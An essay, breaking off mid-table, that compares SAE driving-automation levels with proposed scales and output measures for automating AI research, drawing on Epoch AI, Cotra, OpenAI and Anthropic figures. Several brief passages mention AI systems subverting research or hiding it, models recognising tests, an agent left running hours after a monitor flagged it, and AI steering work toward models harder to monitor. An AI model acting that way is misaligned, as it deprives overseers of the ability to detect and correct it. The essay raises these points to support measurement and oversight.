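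The assigned levels differ even more for The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI program that takes a machine learning idea through experiments to a written paper. Takahashi thinks it can be seen as reaching his Level 4 in a narrow area, because it expresses its hypotheses in ordinary language and tests them on a computer. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which grades research from L0 to L4 by who controls the workflow, executes the tasks and validates the results, lists it at L2 because people must still verify and accept its output. Neither placement is a mistake, so anyone who quotes a research level has to name the scale, which a driver discussing SAE's levels rarely has to do.

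### Levels for building AI

Epoch AI's scale covers only AI development. Its staff listed more than sixty tasks that AI companies perform, in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it assists. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it does the task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective and does not mention SAE.

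In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures, including the share of AI research that AI performs. To measure that share, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude rate them on Epoch AI's levels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

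Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide average for automation could look reassuring even if AI already led every task in one line of research, because people might remain slightly involved in most of the others. They want companies to report a level for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads everything.

The experience of a smaller team supports them. *ZGCM-1* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team built an open AI model for mathematics and web search, then graded its own use of AI. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a five-level scale. The team settled on L4 for deployment and for running and monitoring experiments, L2 for designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm, and L3 for the other seven kinds of task. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5. These are nine people's impressions of their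 own project, but the gap between running experiments and designing models is wide enough that a single level for the project would have described neither. SAE grades a car's features separately for the same reason.

### How the research schemes compare with driving

The table compares four scales that grade research with SAE's, using the general definition of each level.

| Scheme | What job does it divide? | What do people do as the level rises? | Who performs the fallback? | Does it state a domain? | Is the top level unbounded? |
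|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Real-time driving | Drive, then stand ready, then ride | A person up to Level 3, the system at Levels 4 and 5 | Yes, for Levels 1 to 4 | Yes, wherever an ordinary driver could drive |
| Takahashi | Experimental science, including its purpose | Supply less and less | Nobody named | No, he leaves out how hard the problem is | Yes, in its choice of purpose |
| King | Science, including the choice of problems | Intervene less, then set only goals and limits | Nobody named in the levels | Partly, at Levels 3 and 4 | Yes |
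| Epoch AI | Each AI development task separately | Drive, then direct, then supervise | Nobody named; a person corrects errors at 4 | No, only the task | No, 5 applies to one task |
| *ZGCM-1* | AI development, by kind of task | Direct, then approve, then set objectives | People at L2; nobody named above it | No, only the kind of task | Open in its objectives, but only for AI development |

All four keep SAE's ladder, in which numbers rise as people do less. They drop or blur most of what surrounds it.

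### Choosing the question

King, Takahashi and the ZGCM-1 team all reserve their top level for systems that choose their own objectives. SAE's Level 5 has no such requirement, since the passenger still chooses the destination. By that standard, Takahashi's Level 5 would already be full automation, because the person supplies only a purpose. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, follows the driving convention without citing it. At its highest level, the researcher provides an idea and a plan, and the agent runs experiments for hours or days.

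Full automation of AI research should include choosing the research questions, even though SAE's levels leave out choosing the destination. Choosing a destination takes no skill at driving, but choosing a question is a large part of being good at research. King counts the ability to tell important questions from merely tractable ones among the strengths that human scientists still have over AI. The choice also matters for control, since an AI system that sets the research agenda at an AI company could, Pistillo and colleagues argue, steer the work towards models that people would find harder to monitor. A scale also needs a level just below full automation for systems that do everything except choose the questions, since a company might keep that choice for itself long after a machine could make it.

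Even a detailed list of tasks can leave out important decisions. Epoch AI's list includes deciding which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project. Pistillo and colleagues observe that it omits deciding whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. A company could reach 5 on every listed task while people still make that decision, or it could hand the decision to an AI system without changing its ratings.

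### The missing fallback

None of the four research scales separates levels by who performs the fallback, as SAE does between Levels 3 and 4. Suppose two systems run experiments overnight on the same question. When a training run becomes unstable, the first alerts an engineer, and the night's work is lost unless she fixes the problem. The second saves its progress, stops the run and frees the computers. Both fit King's Level 3, but only the first needs an engineer on call. An employer would want to know this when estimating how many people the system replaces.

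King says a complete AI Scientist should notice when a problem is outside its "validated domain" and then ask for human help or independent verification. This combines the limit of an operational design domain with something like a request to intervene. But he treats it as a design rule for all such systems, and his levels do not specify whether anyone must be ready to respond or what the system does if nobody replies.

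The ZGCM-1 scale specifies a fallback only at L2, where people "handle exceptions". At L3, people instead approve consequential decisions. Approval differs from fallback because the person acts before anything has gone wrong and does not have to rescue the work afterwards. At L4, the AI plans, executes and repeats its work within human objectives, but the definition does not specify who handles failures.

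Leaving out the fallback also changes what a level number means. 凤凰网 likened Epoch AI's levels to the grades used for self-driving cars, and both scales run from 0 to 5. But at Epoch AI's Level 4, a person still supervises and corrects the work. In a car, that person would be the driver, and the feature would be at SAE's Level 2 at most. Claude's 26% therefore describes work that people are still expected to supervise, and is not comparable to a trip in a driverless taxi. Yang and colleagues made a similar change for medical robots. At their Level 4, a machine makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.

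Some research needs a fallback, although much work on a computer may not, because a stalled agent, unlike a car stopped in traffic, can wait until morning for an engineer. King warns that a wrong command in a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a safety hazard. Software agents can also do harm while they wait for attention. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it ended. A level describing the agent's normal work would not have specified who was supposed to stop it during that time.

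### Independence and breadth

Another objection to research levels is that they mix how independently a system works with how widely it can work. King's Level 3 system stays within a predefined question, Level 4 has a broad domain, and Level 5 is open-ended. A system moves up these levels by working more widely as well as by needing less help. SAE's levels also mix the two, but only in the step from Level 4 to Level 5.

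King replies that the levels describe only human intervention, and that anyone reporting a level should separately report the system's capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. A Level 3 system might make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. Operators might also closely supervise a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons.

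This fully answers the complaint about quality but only partly answers the one about breadth, because widening a research question moves work from the person to the machine. For example, a chemist who asks for a better catalyst without listing the ingredients to vary leaves the machine to choose them. A scale of human intervention should include breadth of this kind.

The breadth of a system's subject does not determine how much help it needs. A system that could choose all its own questions about one enzyme, run the experiments and interpret them, but do nothing else, would need no more help than one that works across biology. The enzyme system would do too much for King's Level 3, its domain would be too narrow for Level 4, and it would hardly be open-ended. King could fix this by removing the word "broad" from Level 4 and stating the domain next to the level.

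Takahashi avoids the problem by leaving the difficulty of the scientific problem out of his levels, and he notes that SAE chose differently. He expects that AI might soon reach Level 4 on trivial problems but only Level 2 on complex ones. His levels therefore mean little unless the field is named. His top level could even include, in a broad sense, an artificial cell that learned by trial and error to represent its surroundings and stay alive, because it would be pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

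Some scales for AI agents handle breadth better by grading it separately from autonomy. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt SAE's levels to grade an agent's autonomy, and grade its generality and the complexity of its goals on separate scales. A specialised agent can therefore score high on autonomy but low on generality. *OS-MAP* (2025) tests AI systems that operate computers on 416 tasks in 15 applications. It uses a grid with five SAE-inspired automation levels on one axis and the range of situations an agent can handle on the other.

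A generality score is less informative than an operational design domain because it shows how wide a system's range is but not where its limits are. Two systems with the same modest score could differ in whether they can work on large training runs or only small ones, and in whether they need an automatic test to determine when they have succeeded. A research manager would want to know both.

Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting an agent's permissions together with its automation level, which comes closer to specifying an operational design domain. Permissions include how much computing power the agent can use without asking, and whether it can access training runs and the tests used on new models. Their paper contrasts an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with one that can redesign the next model, where a fault could do far more damage. Permissions are also easier to write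 down than most research conditions, but they only cover what a company allows an agent to do, which may be much more than it was designed to do reliably. SAE's domain describes the conditions a system is designed for, so a research domain would have to state those design limits as well as the permissions.

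## The case for measuring research output and tasks instead of levels

A driverless taxi takes about as long to cross a city as a taxi with a driver, so SAE loses little by grading who drives and ignoring how much driving gets done. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company could run numerous copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people work, for as long as it had the computing power. Two companies that left people the same roles would be at the same level, even if one improved its models several times as fast as the other.

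That difference matters to people who fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve so rapidly that people can no longer control them (Fortune, 2026). Whether one happens depends largely on how much research gets done without people, and a role-based level can hide this. Suppose a company keeps one engineer to approve each morning's experiments. Her approval keeps the system off the top level of a role-based scale, even if it takes her ten minutes and the agents then do the work of a thousand people. A forecaster would learn more from the amount of work the agents do than from her role.

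### Taking away the people or the machines

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, defines automation by output. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much a sector's progress would slow if all the people left, and how much if all the AI systems did. Let *B* be the rate of progress with both at work, *A* the rate with AI systems alone, and *H* the rate with humans alone. Each of her three milestones, and her separate threshold for full automation, is a comparison of these rates.

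| Milestone | What happens | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI systems make at least some progress without people | *A* > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems slows progress more than losing the people | *A* > *H* |
| Full automation | Losing all technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | *A* > 0.75 × *B* |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up when the people leave | *A* > *B* |

Farming shows why Cotra starts with adequacy. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because nobody would run the tractors. These losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines depend on each other. So machines can account for most of a sector's output and still be unable to produce anything alone. Chess is at the other end of the scale, because a person who teams up with a computer can do no better than defer to it on every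 move.

Cotra describes her threshold for full automation as somewhat beyond parity, but the two tests are technically independent. A company would meet the threshold without having reached parity if people alone could keep up 90% of its pace and AI systems alone 80%. That is unlikely at a company with thousands of busy agents, since losing them would surely reduce its progress by more than a tenth.

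She calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. In her predictions for 2026, also on Planned Obsolescence, she gave full automation a 10% chance by the end of the year. She imagined people still setting broad goals that would take years, such as finding training methods that need less data, while thousands of agents ran the experiments. The threshold allows this because people can still contribute up to a quarter of the pace. King's scale would put the same arrangement one step below the top because the system would not be choosing its own problems.

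In the later post, Cotra judged that AI agents had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research. She thought that agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she was not certain. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Adequacy would be easy to miss, because no company would turn its research over to AI systems that could barely do it.

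Measuring output still requires defining which work counts as part of the job. Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which includes chip factories and power stations, and sets three milestones for each. The production milestones are much more contentious. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could sustain themselves if every person died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come.

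### An invented case in which the schemes disagree

Alder and Birch are imaginary AI companies, and all the numbers here are invented. Each company's current rate of progress, with both people and AI systems working, is set at 100 points a month.

| Company | AI alone | Humans alone | Cotra's milestone | Level on a scale like SAE's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, first year | 60 | 30 | Past parity | 3 |
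| Alder, second year | 80 | 15 | Full automation | 3 |
| Birch | 0 | 95 | Short of adequacy | 4, for tuning small models |

Alder's agents choose and run most of its experiments. When a large training run becomes unstable, they alert an on-call engineer, who fixes it. Alder would lose those runs and 40 points of progress without people, but it would lose 70 points without the agents, so it is past parity. People still perform the fallback, however, so the system is Level 3 by SAE's reasoning.

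A year later, runs fail less often, and Alder would lose only 20 points without the people. It has fully automated its research by Cotra's threshold, but it is still at Level 3 because it sometimes relies on the engineer for the fallback.

At Birch, one agent tunes small models and handles its own failures, and people do everything else. The agent is at Level 4 in a narrow research domain, but without people Birch would have nothing new to tune.

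A forecaster should prefer Cotra's account of both companies, but the manager who schedules Alder's night shifts needs to know the company's automation level. Her engineers have to be on call in the second year just as in the first, and she can't tell from the 80 points whether Alder would lose a fifth of its work every month or run perfectly until one failure ruined a model.

### Fourteen things to measure

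No company will dismiss its researchers to test whether AI can do their work, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 indirect measures. Some track how far AI has automated research, and others track how fast AI is improving or how well people oversee the work.

| Measure | A weakness that Chan and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Real research is messier than the tests |
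| Trials of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | They do not show whether AI would attempt it unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may recognise that they are in a test |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | The cause of the fall may be unclear |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | People misjudge it |
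| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Time is a poor guide to output |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Reviewers may miss them |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The systems may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
| How a company divides its computing power | Market conditions also affect the division |
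| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Chip prices also affect it |
| Actions that AI may take, and the approval each needs | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The team trials come closest to Cotra's tests. If AI systems working alone beat mixed teams, people would be adding nothing on those tasks, which is supremacy on a small scale. A win for the mixed teams would show that human oversight was useful only if the people had been reviewing the AI's work rather than doing separate parts of the job.

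The last measure is the closest to a level. It is a list of permissions much like the ones Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report.

Chan and colleagues want companies to use several measures together, because each can be misleading. For example, a fall in the number of researchers might indicate automation, but the number could also rise as automation advances. This is because people become more valuable as long as some essential step still requires them.

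They also identify a problem that combining the measures would not solve. A company could automate almost everything and still have to wait for people to set the direction of research. Automating that last step might accelerate progress dramatically, yet the measures would hardly change. A role-based scale handles this case better if it has a separate level for systems that choose the research questions.

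### Where OpenAI's agents spend their effort

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For the United States they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs, but Epoch AI found its entry for computer research scientists much too broad to track AI research. The first task on that entry covers almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list, splitting a task wherever AI might take over the parts at very different times. OpenAI gives short names to the list's six phases:

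1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests, hardware and the serving of models.
5. Analyze experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Each phase has finer divisions. The Run phase, for example, has separate divisions for monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping deployed models available to users.

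OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) applies this list to the company's own coding agents. OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens, the small units of text they produce, by kind of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output.

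Other figures point to rapid growth. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than OpenAI's research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Researchers were asking for less help on one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

Token counts are good evidence that agents are doing more of the work, but a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An instruction to abandon a training run might take ten words and redirect months of effort, while the code for a routine experiment takes thousands. Even if agents made every major decision at OpenAI, planning might still be a small share of their tokens. OpenAI's direct description of people's roles is better evidence that agents do not make every major decision. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge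 which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Running times also need careful interpretation, because a day of an agent's time is not equivalent to a day of a researcher's, and OpenAI found that agents still needed frequent human steering on harder tasks. OpenAI cautions that its measurements are preliminary and miss some agent use, and that easily counted things such as code have an uncertain relationship to progress. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they had much more computing power by then.

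### From eight times the code to faster progress

Anthropic's figures show how much an output measure can overstate a model's capability. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Yet Anthropic judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5, to be "well below the capability level of our human engineers" in its assessment of automated AI research.

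Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Claude also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April it delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But that estimate overstates the time Anthropic saved if nobody would otherwise have done the work.

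In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR found earlier that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

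*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a fourfold productivity gain could mean at least three things. AI might be as useful as making every employee work four times as fast, or as useful as hiring four times as many people, which is worth much less. Or the figure might mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The post uses the first meaning and guesses, with low confidence, that the true figure is about 1.55.

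Faster staff speed up AI progress by a smaller factor than their own speed-up, because experiments also need computing power. The post estimates the rate of research progress as *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is how fast the staff work and *C* is the computing power for experiments. With *C* unchanged, staff who worked four times as fast would make research about 2.15 times as fast. The post attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be roughly 1.75 times as fast. If staff worked 1.55 times as fast, as in the guess, the same calculation would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

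These results depend heavily on the exponents. The post gives a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7 for *L*, and over that range a fourfold gain in staff speed would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. A measured eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to a doubling of the overall pace.

The reason is partly Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would become only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began writing more code and human review became a bottleneck.

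Anthropic argues that the volume of routine work matters a great deal, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up the field considerably without ever choosing a research direction. A scale that reserved its upper levels for systems that choose directions would miss much of that acceleration.

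### What supporters of levels can reply

Cotra's milestones depend on comparisons that nobody makes. METR (2026) has come closest, by having people do some of their tasks without AI, and even that went badly. Its first study, using data from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. For a second study, which began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

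By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group. In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably greater, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most.

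If developers will not give up AI for a few paid tasks, no leading company will give it up entirely to measure *H*. Measuring *A* would mean sending everyone else home. Assigning a role-based level requires neither experiment. The company has to state who is responsible for each part of the work, which it should already know.

Better data might not settle the matter either. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The report found the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all of it came from patchy, voluntary company disclosures, and companies might choose what to share to attract investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed much more, but still voluntarily and using measures they chose.

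Toner and colleagues rank research skills from engineering, through running experiments, to proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Anthropic has since tested something close to proposing ideas. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

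The workshop's participants could interpret a rising share of automated tasks in opposite ways. Some thought each gain would speed up the next. Others thought that AI was finishing the easy tasks and its progress would soon stall, or that people would keep finding new work that AI could not do. A level can accurately describe who does what today while that dispute remains unsettled.

Levels also make it clearer who is responsible. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. Measured by output, people look almost unnecessary, even though they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did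 not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and working out who should have noticed that the scoring rules were a poor guide to larger models requires knowing how roles were divided between people and agents.

### Tasks as the rows of a level scheme

Epoch AI's list could provide much of the detail being asked for while keeping levels. Each task would be a row, and a company would answer SAE's questions separately for each one. The entries below describe an imaginary company.

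| Phase and task | Who does it | Who watches for errors | Who performs the fallback | Research domain | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide: choose the next experiment | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | 0 |
| Design: specify the experiment | Person and agent | Person | Person | Variations on existing methods | 1 |
| Build: write the code | Agent | Agent | Agent, by restoring the last working version | Code with automatic tests | 4 |
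| Run: monitor training | Agent | Agent | On-call engineer | Runs on up to 1,000 chips | 3 |
| Analyze: interpret the results | Agent | Person | Person | Results with a numerical score | 2 |
| Communicate: write a memo | Agent | Person | Person | Internal memos | 2 |

Epoch AI's rating for a task combines the second and third columns and leaves out the last three. With the columns separate, a manager could see that this company needs an engineer on call for training runs but not for coding. Output measures could then usefully supplement the table. OpenAI's token counts, sorted by the same phases, would show how much work falls in each row, so a forecaster could give little weight to a Level 4 task that agents rarely perform.

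The rows would need regular revision. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not have to write memos to each other, and that AI might eventually advance by methods that do not resemble human research. The list would also need new rows if people kept finding work that AI could not do.

Some work does not fit into any row of the table. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes how the software company Scalyr lost its largest customer. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real strength was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product, and spent years building on that. Nobody could have listed that decision as a task at the start. A research project can change direction in the same way, so the table would need another row for whoever is responsible for the project as a whole.

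## Whether level labels inform or mislead

A hurried reader may look only at the level numbers in a table like the one above, just as people discussing driving automation quote "Level 2" or "Level 4" without the definitions behind them. The committee that wrote J3016 wanted the labels to work as shorthand. SAE International says the levels are meant to clarify the driver's role, settle questions of scope in laws and standards, give engineers a framework for specifications, and keep communication clear and stable.

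Critics mostly accept that the levels help engineers, but they object to what happens when advertisers, journalists and legislators use the same numbers.

### How SAE wants the numbers read

SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories, as blood groups do, without ranking them. Level 4 is therefore not "better" than Level 2, and companies will not necessarily sell lower-numbered systems first.

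Recent history supports SAE on the last point, since carmakers have not simply moved up from one level to the next. Mercedes-Benz had the first fully certified Level 3 system in 2022, according to *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025). Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that Mercedes and BMW have since dropped Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis spread.

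Still, calling the levels "nominal" is an overstatement. Unlike the names of two blood groups, the numbers of Levels 1 and 4 couldn't be swapped without losing information, because up to Level 4 the numbers rise as the person's share of the work falls. SAE itself says the distinctions between levels provide "a step-wise progression". It would be more accurate to say that the levels are ordered by what the person has to do, not by quality.

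Because the levels are mutually exclusive, SAE forbids fractions such as 2.5 and phrases such as "partial Level 4". Someone in the driver's seat needs to know whether to stay ready to take over, and they can't learn that from a fractional level.

Averages have a similar defect. The imaginary company's six research tasks average exactly Level 2, but that average doesn't show that an engineer is on call for training runs.

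### Why "Level 2+" breaks the scheme

The car industry in effect uses fractional levels. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. The label "L2++" is also in use, as in the title of Partridge (2026), *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality*.

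Suppose a Level 2 feature keeps a car in its lane on the freeway, and a software update then lets it change lanes, obey traffic lights and turn left across traffic. The car now does much more, but the feature is still Level 2 because the driver must still watch the road and respond to whatever the car misses. Calling the feature "Level 2+" marks an improvement in the machine on a scale that measures how work is divided between the driver and the car, and a buyer could easily conclude that the driver is allowed to pay a little less attention.

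SAE prohibits the term "Level 2+", but Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wants it formally defined because companies will use it anyway. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he proposes applying it to any Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or take a ramp onto another road. He wants lawmakers to regulate such features together with Level 3, arguing that drivers stop paying attention when a car drives itself almost perfectly and are then blamed for crashes.

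Koopman's dividing line would fit into J3016 without a new level. A feature's operational design domain covers whether it can handle intersections, so "Level 2, on city streets including intersections" would give the same information, and lawmakers could attach stricter rules to that domain. But people would have to quote the domain along with the level, and they often leave it out.

### Rungs and missing conditions

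In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argue that the levels now serve developers better than the public. The two social researchers had spent three years interviewing the people who build the technology. They object to what people may infer from the level numbers and to what the numbers leave out.

Stayton and Stilgoe argue that the numbered levels lead readers to think automation advances in a straight line, simply replaces human work, and should continue until no people remain. They doubt that SAE's description of the levels as "nominal" can overcome most people's intuitions about numbered categories. Headlines give their view some support. Božović's, for example, is about what it would take for Waymo's Level 4 cars to be Level 5, as if that were the natural next step. A city might gain more from a larger Level 4 service or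 better bus lanes than from Level 5 cars.

SAE level numbers leave out the conditions a system depends on. Stayton and Stilgoe point out that Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport were both called Level 4, though they had little in common. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since 1987. Simple automation was enough on these lines, as it is for airport people movers. Stayton and Stilgoe therefore want developers to describe the places, infrastructure and behaviour of other road users that a system needs, instead of using numbered levels.

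This objection applies more to how people use the levels than to J3016, which requires a domain alongside any level from 1 to 4. But SAE made the domain easier to forget by giving only the level a number. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) would correct this with a code that gives the SAE level followed by symbols for the country, the other road users, the type of road and the speed. The code is precise but, like J3016, unsuitable for advertising.

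Stayton and Stilgoe are less convincing when they call an unconditional level "nonsensical" because a car that can drive in Phoenix would fail in Rome or New Delhi. SAE's 2021 edition, published a year after their article, sets the Level 5 benchmark by region.

The history of the levels helps explain why people so often call Level 4 "full" automation. In 2013, the US road safety agency NHTSA published a scale that ended at Level 4, "full automation". The highest category on the German BASt scale was also "full automation", although it allowed for limits on the system. SAE then added Level 5 and moved the word "full" to it. Anyone who had learned the older scales would naturally call a robotaxi confined to one city fully automated. Specialists still confuse Level 4 with Level 5. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a scholarly review, wrongly describes a Level 4 vehicle as driving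 without supervision "under all conditions".

### Labels based on the person's responsibility

In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) replaces the levels with five modes centered on the person in the driver's seat. The modes are meant for discussions with consumers and legislators, while engineers would continue to use J3016. "Other safety" in the table means jobs such as buckling up children, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

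| Mode | Who drives? | Who keeps the driving safe? | Who handles other safety? | Nearest SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with help | Person | Person | 1 and part of 2 |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Person | Person | 2 and 3 |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person | 4 and 5 |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | 4 and 5, plus safety work outside the levels |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Trained safety driver | No separate level |

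The modes also suggest who is liable. In supervised mode, the person is responsible unless the vehicle does something that no reasonable driver could have corrected. In automated mode, the person is not responsible for driving errors but still has to fasten the children's seat belts. During road testing, the organisation running the test is responsible. Koopman later cut the list to four modes: driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing (autoevolution, *AV safety expert proposes a new classification for autonomy levels*).

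Koopman puts SAE's Level 3 in his supervised mode, which requires people to watch the road, because they may have to act without warning. SAE's burst tyre example allows for that possibility, but SAE also says the user "need not supervise" the system. Someone reading a book at Level 3 would therefore follow SAE's rules but break Koopman's. His modes change what drivers may do at Level 3 as well as how it is described. Whether the stricter rule is necessary depends on how reliably people can take over.

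*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports, proposes an even simpler scheme in which consumers are told only whether they are "driving" or "riding". "Driving" covers technology designed for use with a driver in the driver's seat, and "riding" covers technology meant to work with no driver in the vehicle. But a car with a Level 4 freeway feature needs a driver on the roads before and after the freeway, and that driver may safely sleep in between, so either word would mislead if applied to the whole trip.

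Seppelt and colleagues also question whether anyone can divide driving so neatly. A driver with an automated system has new tasks, such as monitoring the system, responding to its messages and deciding whether conditions are suitable for using it. *Unsafe At Any Level*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that levels describe "who does what" and neglect how people and machines work together. It adds that Tom Sheridan, whose scale for undersea machines dates from 1978, said he never intended such levels as a prescription for design. This criticism applies strongly to research, because checking thousands of results from AI agents is a job that hardly existed before the agents did, and a list of the tasks people used to do would omit it.

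The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, wrote to SAE on 17 March 2022 about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers". The confusion was over how Level 2 differs from Levels 3 to 5, especially in what the person in the driver's seat is responsible for. The alliance praised J3016 and proposed talks on clearer supporting material or changes to the standard.

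The carmakers and Koopman both want one prominent line between the driver's responsibility and the vehicle's, but the carmakers draw it below Level 3 and Koopman draws it above. Anyone designing a simpler scheme has to decide which side Level 3 belongs on.

### What people understand by the labels

In July 2018, Seppelt and colleagues tested how wording affected understanding of automation levels among 292 licensed drivers who owned a vehicle. SAE's names and definitions went to 111 drivers, and the other 181 read one of three sets of alternatives intended to be friendlier. For each type of automation, participants ticked the jobs they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. The table shows which wording produced more accurate answers.

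| SAE level and name | Best-scoring alternative | More accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Intervention technology | SAE |
| 1: Driver assistance | Assisted driving | Alternative |
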